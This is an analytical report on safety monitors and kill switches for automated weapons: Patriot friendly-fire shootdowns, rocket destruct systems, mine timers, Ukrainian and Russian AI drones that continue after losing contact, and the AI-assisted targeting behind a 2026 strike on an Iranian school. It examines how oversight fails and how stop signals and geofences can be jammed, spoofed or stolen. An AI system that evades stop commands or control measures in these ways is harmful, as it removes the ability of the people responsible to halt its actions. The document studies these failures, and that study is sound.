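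Two other accounts give a different sequence. The Washington Post reported that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Breaking Defense reported that the Army had taken the batteries out of automatic mode and that a misunderstood order put one back into it. However, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary, in which the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". Riggs's sources also describe an order to bring the launchers up to "operate", which set off an automated launch. Both descriptions fit Hawley's version better than the Post's or Breaking Defense's, although only Hawley addresses what the director intended.

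The director misjudged what his order would do because its effect depended on the battery's mode. In semi-automatic mode, "ready" would only have prepared the launchers, as he wanted. The designers could have required a separate command to fire after the launchers became ready, or made the batteries return to semi-automatic mode whenever someone lifted the hold. A ban on lifting the hold while a target was on the screen would also have prevented the accident, but it would have left the battery unable to fire at a real missile.

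An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director because he did not terminate the engagement after the missiles launched. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### Why the crew was not an independent monitor

The Patriot crews could stop a launch, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the Patriot system itself. Its radar detected the object, its software assigned the symbol on the crew's display, and its equipment sent the identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

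Even the IFF query added little in the Tornado case. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile partly because it did not reply, so the crew counted the same evidence twice when they treated the lack of a reply as confirmation.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The British inquiry thought that a crew with a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

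Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, made a general version of this argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. He concluded that keeping humans in the loop is "of little and declining benefit" as a safeguard for complex new technologies. According to Breaking Defense's account of the report, this is because people who get all their information from a machine are not really an independent check on it. Danzig told its reporter that designers should plan from the start for what could go wrong, because they cannot rely on the human as much as they would like.

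Three other incidents in Riggs's account show that people can still catch this kind of error. Before the invasion, a Raytheon employee burst into a command post in Kuwait shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers there said they had nearly shot down an F/A-18. On 2 April, the other F/A-18 also appeared as a ballistic missile to a battery about 100 miles further south. The battery's officers had more time, examined the flight data despite orders to launch, and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missile tracks at once and did not fire, because its commanders no longer trusted the display. These cases count against the strongest reading of Danzig's claim, but the people who stopped the errors had more time, information from elsewhere or a recent reason for doubt.

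More accurate data alone would not have been enough. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Ding notes that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show the rate of climb, so operators had to work it out during combat by comparing altitude readings.

### Training and vigilance

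Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, was not surprised by the shootdowns. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Patriot operates lower down, where objects are easier to confuse. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

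During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley says the Army then became complacent and relied on that mode without enough evidence that it was trustworthy. He warned about this in 1992, but his warning had no effect.

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's investigation found that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to supervise it, and had not accepted that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating one by hand. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an Army briefing that also found fault with the training, saying that 12 years of focusing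 mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft. The British inquiry adds that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.

That training suited a war with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft, but in 2003 the proportions were reversed. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. If every flight passed within range of a battery, Patriot's two shootdowns amounted to an error rate of about 0.005% of friendly flights. Yet they were also two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. A crew that trusted the system because it nearly always classified aircraft correctly would have been badly misled about how often it was right when it classified an object as a missile.

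Better training could have made the crews more likely to wait or check the speed data, but it could not have given them another source of information about what was in the air.

### Designing a monitor for Patriot

Suppose engineers had added a separate device that could block a launch but not order one. It might have used IFF replies, planned air corridors or a second radar. The estimates below assume that the device had the data it needed.

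| Check | Would it have saved the Tornado? | Would it have saved the F/A-18? | Justified shots blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if the object gives a friendly IFF reply | No | Unclear | Almost none |
| Block if it is in a planned corridor at the expected height and speed | Yes | Probably not | Few against ballistic missiles, perhaps more against anti-radiation missiles |
| Block unless a different type of radar also detects a missile | Possibly | Probably | One in 20 if that radar detects 95% of missiles |

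An IFF check would not have protected the Tornado, because its transponder was silent. Loading the Mode 1 codes might have helped if only Mode 4 had failed, but a power failure could have disabled both modes. The check's effect for the F/A-18 depends on whether the aircraft's transponder was working and whether the monitor sent its query to the aircraft or to the position of a ghost track. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" during the war. One advantage of the check is that it would seldom block a shot at a real missile, since missiles send no reply. It could do so if a friendly aircraft nearby answered the query or an enemy copied the unencrypted Mode 1 code.

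The Tornado was following the published height and speed procedures for its return to base, so a corridor check should have been able to recognise it. But the battery would have needed to know the route, and it had not even received its Mode 1 identification codes. The check would probably not have protected the F/A-18, because a ghost track shaped like a ballistic missile's path would not have matched the height and speed expected in a corridor.

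A corridor check that ignored height and speed would protect more aircraft, but it would also protect any missile that crossed the corridor. If a tenth of missile paths did so, the check would have blocked about one of the nine justified engagements. Anti-radiation missiles are a problem even for a check that includes height and speed, because the Tornado's ordinary descent was so similar to one that Patriot misclassified it. An enemy who learned the routes could also aim missiles along them.

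A second, non-Patriot radar would have been most useful against the ghost tracks. It would have measured the same descent for the Tornado, and the same broad criteria might still have misclassified the aircraft. Tracking the aircraft from the time it left Iraq would have provided better evidence that it was a jet flying home.

The second radar is also the check most likely to block a justified shot, because it has to detect the missile itself. With a detection rate of 95%, the chance of blocking at least one of nine justified engagements is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. At 99%, it is still about 9%. Combining all three checks would protect aircraft best, but it would also block justified shots most often, because any one check could stop a launch.

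### When holding fire is dangerous

Not firing is a safe fallback for an air-defence battery only if the target is harmless or something else can stop it, because an incoming missile will keep flying after a monitor blocks the battery from firing. An AI-flown aircraft has a safer fallback, since an autopilot can bring it home if a monitor stops the AI from flying it.

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. According to Ding, technical specialists had developed a fix but had not made it a priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. A monitor that wrongly blocked a launch could have the same result, though no monitor intervened at Dhahran.

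The Iraqi missiles of 2003 allow a rough comparison. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot certainly or probably destroyed all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. A perfect monitor would have saved the three airmen. If it also blocked a fraction *b* of the nine justified engagements, and each missile that got through killed *L* people on average, it would have saved more lives than it cost only if

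9 × *b* × *L* < 3, or *b* < 1/(3*L*)

If each missile killed one person, the monitor could block up to a third of justified shots without losing more lives than it saved. If each killed 28, as at Dhahran, it could block no more than about 1.2%. A second radar that blocked one justified shot in 20 would save lives overall only if the average missile killed fewer than seven people. Dhahran was an unusually deadly hit, so 28 is probably too high for an average, but the coalition also feared chemical warheads. The comparison leaves out damage to equipment and any missions that pilots flew differently to avoid their own side's missiles.

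Delaying a launch is a milder intervention than blocking it. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A monitor could hold fire until the last moment at which an interception was still possible, much as Auto GCAS waits until a pull-up is urgent. But a human check takes time and makes a successful interception less likely, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have been able to wait half a minute, but the crew that shot down White believed they had only seconds.

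The right fallback also depends on the threat. A battery facing an anti-radiation missile might switch off its radar so that the missile has no signal to follow, though the troops it protects would then have no cover from other missiles. Switching off the radar does nothing against a ballistic missile aimed at a barracks. If the battery holds fire and the missile is real, the people there depend on another battery or on reaching shelter.

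### Operator error or procurement

The board that recommended a reprimand blamed the tactical director for what he did in the final seconds. Ding looks much further back, to how the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software. They used a "waterfall" process, in which developers settle the requirements first and then design, build and test the system in sequence. Soldiers try it only near the end, when major changes are expensive.

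The strongest evidence for Ding's explanation is that people had found several of the problems before the war. IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not fix the fault or cover it in operator training. The Army's own investigators began by examining how alert the crews were, but eventually warned against blaming them too much and pointed to decisions made early in Patriot's design.

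In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) similarly treats operator mistakes in the Tornado shootdown as products of the surrounding system, and asks why each action made sense to the person who took it. The Tornado crew followed their rules and training, so another crew taught the same rules would probably not have changed the outcome.

Ding accepts that the F/A-18 shootdown fits his theory less well, because the interaction between radars would have been hard to discover during development. But the Army discovered it before White's death. Riggs repeatedly saw false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion, and an internal Army report described the same problem in a battery in Jordan. The Army had not passed that information on to Patriot units in Kuwait. Involving soldiers earlier in the design might not have prevented the false tracks, but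 a warning from Jordan could have given crews a reason to check the speed.

Ding's evidence that a different process would be safer is weaker. His example is software that planners used for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which its developers updated within hours as users reported problems. He acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a failure would have had different consequences from a wrongly fired missile. Operator error and procurement are also compatible explanations, since the director misread the state of the batteries and the design let one ambiguous order launch a missile.

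### What changed afterwards

The RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations in May 2004. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors, sharing more information between air-defence systems and giving operators more control. Ding reports that the US military upgraded the software and adjusted the displays and controls, but argues that it left the development process largely unchanged.

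The Army has also worked on connecting different types of radar, which would give crews some of the independent information they lacked in 2003. Janes reports a test in New Mexico in which a new command system used two Patriot radars and two Sentinel radars. The Army judged the test successful, although one interceptor did not launch as planned. Linked radars help only if the software keeps their evidence separate, because otherwise a false track could reach every battery at once.

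Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army still did not fully understand how Patriot's operating environment differed from the one its automatic mode was designed for. Other air defence systems have also shot down friendly aircraft. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman in December 2024, and how commanders recognised the mistake too late to stop it.

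## Stopping a weapon after launch: destruct systems, mine timers and jammed drones

An Army board thought the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown should have ended the engagement even after the Patriot missiles had launched. Stopping a weapon at that stage requires a device on board. The device either responds to an outside signal or acts alone. Rockets have carried such devices for decades, and a treaty sets reliability limits for the timers in some land mines. AI-guided drones in Ukraine are harder to stop, because the jamming that gives armies a reason to make drones autonomous also blocks any signal to turn them off.

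### Destroying a missile in flight

Large rockets and some ballistic missiles carry a flight termination system, usually explosive charges that tear open the fuel tanks. O'Callaghan explains in *Termination shock* (2023) that the system is meant to make the rocket explode almost instantly, so that it cannot veer off course largely intact and crash into a populated area.

Safety officers at the launch site calculate a missile's predicted impact point, which is where it would land if it lost all thrust at that moment. They draw boundary lines around the places they have to protect and destroy the missile if the predicted point reaches a line. They cannot wait until the missile itself is over a town, because it would keep moving after its engines stopped. NASA's Safeguard, the geofencing device for small drones, works on the same principle.

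For a missile flying level at speed *v* and height *H*, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curve, the predicted impact point is ahead of the missile by

*v* × √(2*H*/*g*)

A missile moving at 1,500 metres per second at a height of 50 kilometres would take about 101 seconds to fall, so its predicted impact point is about 150 kilometres ahead. If the engines add 30 metres per second each second, that point moves forward at 1,500 + 30 × 101 ≈ 4,500 metres per second, three times as fast as the missile. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a human typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to end a flight. The boundary lines must therefore allow for the point moving 14 to 23 kilometres during the decision. An automatic unit on board decides in milliseconds, and if it took ten milliseconds, the point would move 45 metres.

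The destruct equipment traditionally has its own radio receivers and batteries, so that a fault in the missile does not disable it. In August 1998, an exposed wire short-circuited the guidance computer of a Titan IV rocket about 40 seconds after lift-off from Florida. The rocket went out of control, but the destruct system still worked when officers triggered it about five seconds later.

Human officers also depend on radio data from the rocket, and a sudden loss of contact can be hard to interpret. In May 2017, a safety officer in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact with it. The company later traced the lost signal to a programming error in ground equipment, so this was apparently a false trip. In January 2018, an Ariane 5 flew over a town in French Guiana on the wrong heading, and controllers later lost contact with it. Nobody destroyed it, and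 it put its satellites into orbit, though lower than planned.

An automatic unit avoids this problem because it carries the boundary lines on board and needs no radio link. In 2017 a SpaceX Falcon 9 carried such a unit on the first launch from Cape Canaveral without a person ready to press the destruct button. The unit can keep checking the rocket's position after it passes over the horizon. The launch site also no longer has to reconfigure its radio equipment for each rocket, which often took 72 hours.

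Destroying a missile is a safe fallback only if the debris can fall somewhere harmless. When a Long March 3B rocket veered off course just after lift-off in China in 1996, officials did not use its destruct system because they feared hitting valuable buildings nearby, according to a retired US Air Force officer. The rocket crashed near a village, killing six people by the official count, but independent reports suggest hundreds died. In 2011, officers in California destroyed an unarmed Minuteman missile that was heading inland instead of out to sea. They could not confirm whether anyone was underneath, but the debris injured nobody.

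### Starship's delayed break-up

During the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship on 20 April 2023, the rocket's automatic unit gave the destruct command, but the rocket did not break up. O'Callaghan's frame-by-frame account gives the timing.

| Time after lift-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 8 s | The fifth and sixth of 33 engines fail |
| 1 min 21 s | The rocket can no longer steer with its engines |
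| 2 min 21 s | It starts to rotate |
| 3 min 12 s | The termination system activates |
| 3 min 59 s | The rocket explodes |

The delay was 47 seconds by this timeline. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, put it at about 40, and Fortune (2023) reports "nearly a minute".

SpaceX said all the detonators fired as expected. But the charges did not rupture the tanks quickly enough. Musk thought denser air lower down had helped to destroy the rocket. It was over the Gulf of Mexico by then, so the debris fell into the sea. The FAA (2023), which licenses US commercial launches, accepted a mishap report with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system.

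Testing the unit's software would not have revealed this fault, because the software worked correctly. Engineers would have had to show that the charges could break up a rocket of that size. In the level-flight example, if the missile's engines kept running for 40 seconds after the command, its predicted impact point would move by about 200 kilometres.

Starship also flew for 111 seconds between losing its steering and receiving the destruct command. This was probably because the unit's rules concerned where the rocket was going, and a rocket that cannot steer endangers nobody as long as its wreckage would fall into the sea. Like the border check for a drone, such a rule covers faults with many different causes, but it doesn't react to a fault until the fault becomes dangerous.

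### The rule for mine timers

A scattered land mine stays where it falls, so its makers limit the danger with a self-destruct timer. *Amended Protocol II* to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and the two features together must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

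The share still working is

share whose timer fails × share of those whose backup also fails

If 10% of the timers fail, the backup may fail in no more than 1% of those mines, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Suppose a manufacturer tests the backup on ordinary mines and finds that it fails 1% of the time. That result meets the limit only if the two failures are independent. If one timer failure in 20 comes from damage that also disables the backup, such as a hard landing, the share becomes

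0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.00595

In a field of 10,000 mines, about 60 would still work after 120 days, instead of the permitted ten.

US mines use the battery as the backup to the self-destruct timer, because the mine needs electrical power to work and the battery runs down within 90 to 120 days. If the battery dies early, the timer cannot destroy the mine, but the mine can no longer respond to a victim either, so this shared fault is fairly safe. A more dangerous fault would stop the timer and also make the battery last longer than planned.

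### How often the timers fail

In 2002 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, compared the Pentagon's reliability figures with evidence from the 1991 Gulf War. US forces reported scattering about 118,000 self-destructing mines, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon claimed that 0.01% of these mines fail to self-destruct, which would have left about 12 duds. A clearance company, Conventional Munitions Systems, reported finding 1,977 duds in one of the seven sectors into which Kuwait had divided the battlefield.

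The Department of Defense replied that the company had misidentified some of what it found. The company had reported 746 duds of an artillery-fired mine called RAAM, although US forces had fired only 432 RAAM mines. But the department offered no alternative count, and its own mine programme manager had visited the clearance work and judged it thorough and accurate.

Leaving out the artillery mines avoids that dispute. Nearly all the mines were Gators, which aircraft drop as a mix of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. The table compares the Gators found in the one Kuwaiti sector with all those dropped in the war and includes other figures from GAO's report.

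| Evidence | Mines counted | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon programme office's claim | All self-destructing types | 0.01% |
| Army field manual, 1998 | All scattered types | 2–5% |
| Kuwait, Gator anti-tank mines | 205 found of 89,235 dropped | At least 0.2% |
| Kuwait, Gator anti-personnel mines | 841 found of 27,535 dropped | At least 3.1% |
| Army study, 2000, RAAM mines | Short and long timers | Over 7% and over 10% |
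| Test of the Volcano mine system | 564 tested | 66, or 11.7% |

If the company identified the mines correctly, the Kuwaiti percentages are minimums, because many Gators fell outside its sector. The figures also measure different things. At least 24 of the Volcano failures were mines that had never armed, and only one was a dud that could still explode.

The 3.1% dud rate for anti-personnel Gators is about 300 times the Pentagon's claim, yet it would satisfy the treaty's first limit if the other sectors held few more duds. The second limit is harder to judge because nobody reported how many of the 841 duds were dead after 120 days. It would allow about 28 of the 27,535 mines to still work by then, so at least 813 of the duds would have to be dead. The clearance workers treated all the duds as hazardous, and some believed they had seen Gators explode without any trigger more than a year after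 the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. A mine with a flat battery may therefore still be dangerous even if it no longer works as a mine.

The programme office had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and none was left live. That result would normally support a failure rate below about one in 22,000, but only for mines handled in a similar way and used on similar ground. The Army warns in its manuals that the mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces. One type did badly even without those conditions. According to court documents cited by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against land mines, 40% of one system's anti-personnel mines were hazardous duds.

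A self-destruct timer can endanger people nearby even when it works. The mines self-destruct between 80% and 100% of the way through the set time, so one set for 15 days may explode any time from day 12. Disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching a Gator dud, about one and a half times the longest setting.

In March 2026, Iranian state media published images of what appeared to be Gator anti-tank mines near Shiraz and reported several deaths. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that such mines can explode when civilians move them. The 10% and one-in-1,000 limits cover only anti-personnel mines, so they would not have applied.

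### What drones in Ukraine do when the link fails

A drone pilot normally steers by radio, and jamming can cut the link before the drone reaches its target. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Ukraine began using AI on a large scale in 2025 to guide short-range drones through the end of an attack. Winged drones that can reach about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026.

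The usual method is "target lock", in which an operator marks a target on the video feed and the drone's software then tracks it. If the link fails, the drone completes the attack. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described the method to Business Insider, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. He gave the example of the Hornet, a winged attack drone. It communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection even without jamming. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* describes the TFL-1, a guidance module that adds target lock to various drones.

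Zhluktenko says that people remain heavily involved in every system now on the battlefield. But an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, says that the Hornet can select its own target once it is over Russian-held territory, even without a connection (Modern Ghana, *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*). Both accounts could be true if units use the same drone in different ways.

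Some drones reportedly continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones by truck to positions near Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. It said that drones that lost their signal followed planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. Drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that in an earlier trial near Bakhmut, drones lost contact on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked them. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports his claim that searchers later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there, though nobody saw the drones select their targets. It also reports that such drones are not in wide use.

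Russia has used drones with no communication link. In July 2026, one killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that people sent it towards the area and it then chose its own target, most likely the station's propane tanks. Investigators found an Nvidia computer but no communication antennas in the wreckage. Another Russian model, the V2U, can fly for up to an hour at 60 kilometres per hour and attack without human help, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*.

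| Drone | Who chooses the target | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with target lock | The operator | Completes the attack |
| Hornet | The operator, or the drone by one account | Completes the attack, or may select a target |
| Drones in the June 2025 air-base attack | Planners, with software to detect the aircraft | Followed a planned route, and the warhead activated on detecting a target |
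| Drones in Kokhanovskyi's trial | The drone, by his account | Searched a set area and attacked |
| V2U and the Zaporizhzhia drone | The drone | Needs no link |

These systems all continue when they lose contact. Many civilian drones fly home instead, which is safe for a camera drone. If weapons did the same, a jammer could turn back every attack.

### Stopping on command or stopping on silence

A remote kill switch can stop a drone either when the drone receives a stop command or when it loses a signal that permits it to continue. Jamming can block the stop command and leave the first kind of drone running, whereas it stops the second kind by blocking the permission signal.

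Suppose jamming cuts the link in 60% of attacks, and 20 attacks in every 1,000 would hit the wrong target unless someone stopped them. Suppose also that an operator with a working link always notices the mistake in time.

| Per 1,000 attacks | Stop on command | Stop on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks prevented | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Legitimate attacks lost | 0 of 980 | 588 of 980 |

Making drones stop when they lose contact prevents 12 more wrong attacks but also stops 588 legitimate ones, or 49 for each wrong attack prevented. Heavier jamming doesn't change that ratio, because it raises both numbers by the same proportion. The ratio depends on how often attacks go wrong. If one in ten would hit the wrong target, the army would lose nine legitimate attacks for each additional wrong one it prevented.

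As a compromise, target lock allows a drone that has lost its link to finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen, but not to search for a new one. A remote command to stop would be of little use in the last moments anyway, because a rocket safety officer can take up to five seconds to decide, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 140 metres in that time.

A drone that searches by itself needs a different safeguard, because it may fly for many minutes without anyone seeing what it is doing. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert said that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and threaten civilians or its own side's troops.

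### Limits on board the drone

Designers can build some limits into the drone so that it stops without a signal. US policy also restricts the time and area in which such weapons may engage. The table compares these limits with a remote command.

| Limit | What it needs | How an enemy could interfere | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A clock | Very difficult | Mistakes before time runs out |
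| Area | Position and a stored map | Fake satellite signals | Wrong targets inside the area |
| Target type | A camera and recognition software | Decoys and camouflage | Civilians near a permitted type of target |
| Battery | Nothing extra | Very difficult | Mistakes while power lasts |
| Remote command | A radio link and a secret code | Jamming, or a stolen code | Mistakes that nobody notices in time |

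A timer is the easiest of these to verify, and a short limit greatly reduces the area a drone can endanger, because that area shrinks with the square of the flight time. A V2U that flew for its full hour could reach any point within 60 kilometres, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If a timer ended the flight after ten minutes, the drone could reach only 10 kilometres, and the area would fall to about 314 square kilometres, a thirty-sixth of the original. The battery also limits flight time, but it usually lasts far longer than a mission requires.

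Designers also have to decide what happens to the warhead when the timer expires. The V2U's 2.9-kilogram warhead can wreck a vehicle. If the timer only cuts the motor, the drone falls with a live warhead and becomes something like a mine. A separate device could disarm the fuse, but the record of mine timers suggests that armies should test it on sand, snow and concrete before accepting a claim of 99.99% reliability.

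A geofence is only as reliable as the drone's estimate of its position. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes fake satellite signals meant to destroy drones by making them register an altitude much higher than their real one. A drone that accepted the false altitude might descend into the ground. An enemy could also fake a drone's location, either to trigger the geofence while the drone is still inside the permitted area or to keep a stray drone flying after it has left.

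One manufacturer guards against fake satellite signals by comparing the satellite position with readings from the drone's own sensors. Some drones in Ukraine can also find their position by matching camera images to stored satellite maps, and a geofence could use that position because fake radio signals cannot alter it. But the drone still needs a rule for when the sources disagree. If it stops at every disagreement, the enemy can stop it by faking one source, but if it always relies on the camera, fog or snow could make it misjudge its position.

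Restricting the target type would probably not have prevented the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. If investigators are right about the propane tanks, the drone found the kind of object its makers had trained it to attack. A monitor would have allowed the attack unless it could also recognise a petrol station with civilians nearby. A boundary around the city would have kept the drone away, but the people who launched it had sent it there. On-board limits only protect against a drone that departs from its orders, so they would not stop an attack ordered on a civilian area.

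### False stop signals

An enemy who could forge a stop command that a drone accepts would have a better weapon than a jammer. Drone makers can make the command very hard to guess by requiring it to contain a secret 64-bit number, which has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. An enemy who tried a million values per second during an hour-long flight would have about a one in five billion chance of finding the right one.

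Stealing the stop code is a more realistic danger, because attack drones crash in enemy territory. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the recognition software in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage was unencrypted and still readable. If a whole fleet shared one stop code and stored it unencrypted too, the enemy could recover it from a single wreck and stop every other drone. Giving each drone its own single-use code would confine the damage to the captured drone and prevent the enemy from recording a genuine command and replaying it to other drones.

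Someone could still steal the full list of codes from a headquarters or a supplier. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the enemy gets the list and stops every attack. The enemy would then stop an average of 49 of the 980 legitimate attacks, while the switch would prevent eight wrong ones. Commanders would have reason to keep the switch only if preventing one wrong attack was worth losing about six legitimate ones. With a 1% chance of theft, that falls to just over one legitimate attack for each wrong one prevented.

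### Whether to fit a remote switch

Armies have practical reasons to leave out a remote switch. Jamming would often block the signal, and the receiver adds cost and weight to drones that Ukraine builds by the million. A two-way link also helps the enemy find the drone. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that the ordinary version of Russia's Molniya attack drone needs an operator and a radio link, which Ukrainian jammers and detectors can exploit. The AI version needs neither, so Ukraine has to shoot it down. The US is similarly cautious with nuclear missiles. As far as is publicly known, it fits destruct systems to missiles on test flights but not to those on alert, since an enemy with the codes could disable the missiles.

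Militaries also face pressure to match opponents who accept fewer restrictions. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". That argument is about military advantage and is no reason to think the drones would make fewer mistakes.

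Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational argument for autonomy, but argues that the risk of unintended attacks and escalation is also highest then, because nobody can recall the weapon. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Target lock could meet that requirement if the operator had five seconds before marking the target, but a drone that chose a target after losing its link could not.

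A remote switch also lets an operator stop a weapon if circumstances change after launch, such as when a ceasefire is declared or friendly troops are reported in the area. On-board time and map limits can't account for these events because they are set before take-off.

Some of the objections apply more to a two-way link than to a switch. A receiver that only picks up a stop command need not transmit, so it is much harder to detect. If the drone carries on without a signal, jamming the receiver leaves it no worse off than a drone without one. The main remaining risk is a stolen code. The drone's AI can stay on board, as it must for the drone to work under jamming. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that a weapon relying on a model in a distant data centre would stop working if the connection broke, though that dependence would also let a supplier disable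 the software.

The receiver would be more useful on a long flight with little jamming. A short-range drone may reach its target within minutes and be jammed for much of the way, so a time limit and a human choice of target provide most of the available protection. A Hornet may fly for more than an hour and lose its satellite link only in the final dive. An operator could call it back at almost any point before then, so the military case for leaving out the switch is much weaker.

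## AI that advises on targets: failures a monitor cannot easily see

Limits on a drone's flight time or area cannot help when people send a weapon to the wrong place. On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the United States hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab with Tomahawk cruise missiles. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead.

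The error was in the target list, which staff at US Central Command had prepared with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven is a decision-support system, so it only advises people. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies possible targets and recommends weapons (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). A monitor for Maven has to catch a bad recommendation before people act on it, because there are no flight controls to disconnect.

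### What is known about AI's part in the strike

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the public account comes from unnamed officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth plan to hold the report back until after November's midterm elections at the earliest. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the Pentagon had also not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told him that the inquiry was meant to replace that review.

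The accounts largely agree that the targeting database still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the database. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the missiles almost certainly flew to the coordinates they had been given.

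AI's contribution is less clear. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Reports also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. All three reports could be true if the wrong entry was already in the database when Claude ranked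 the list.

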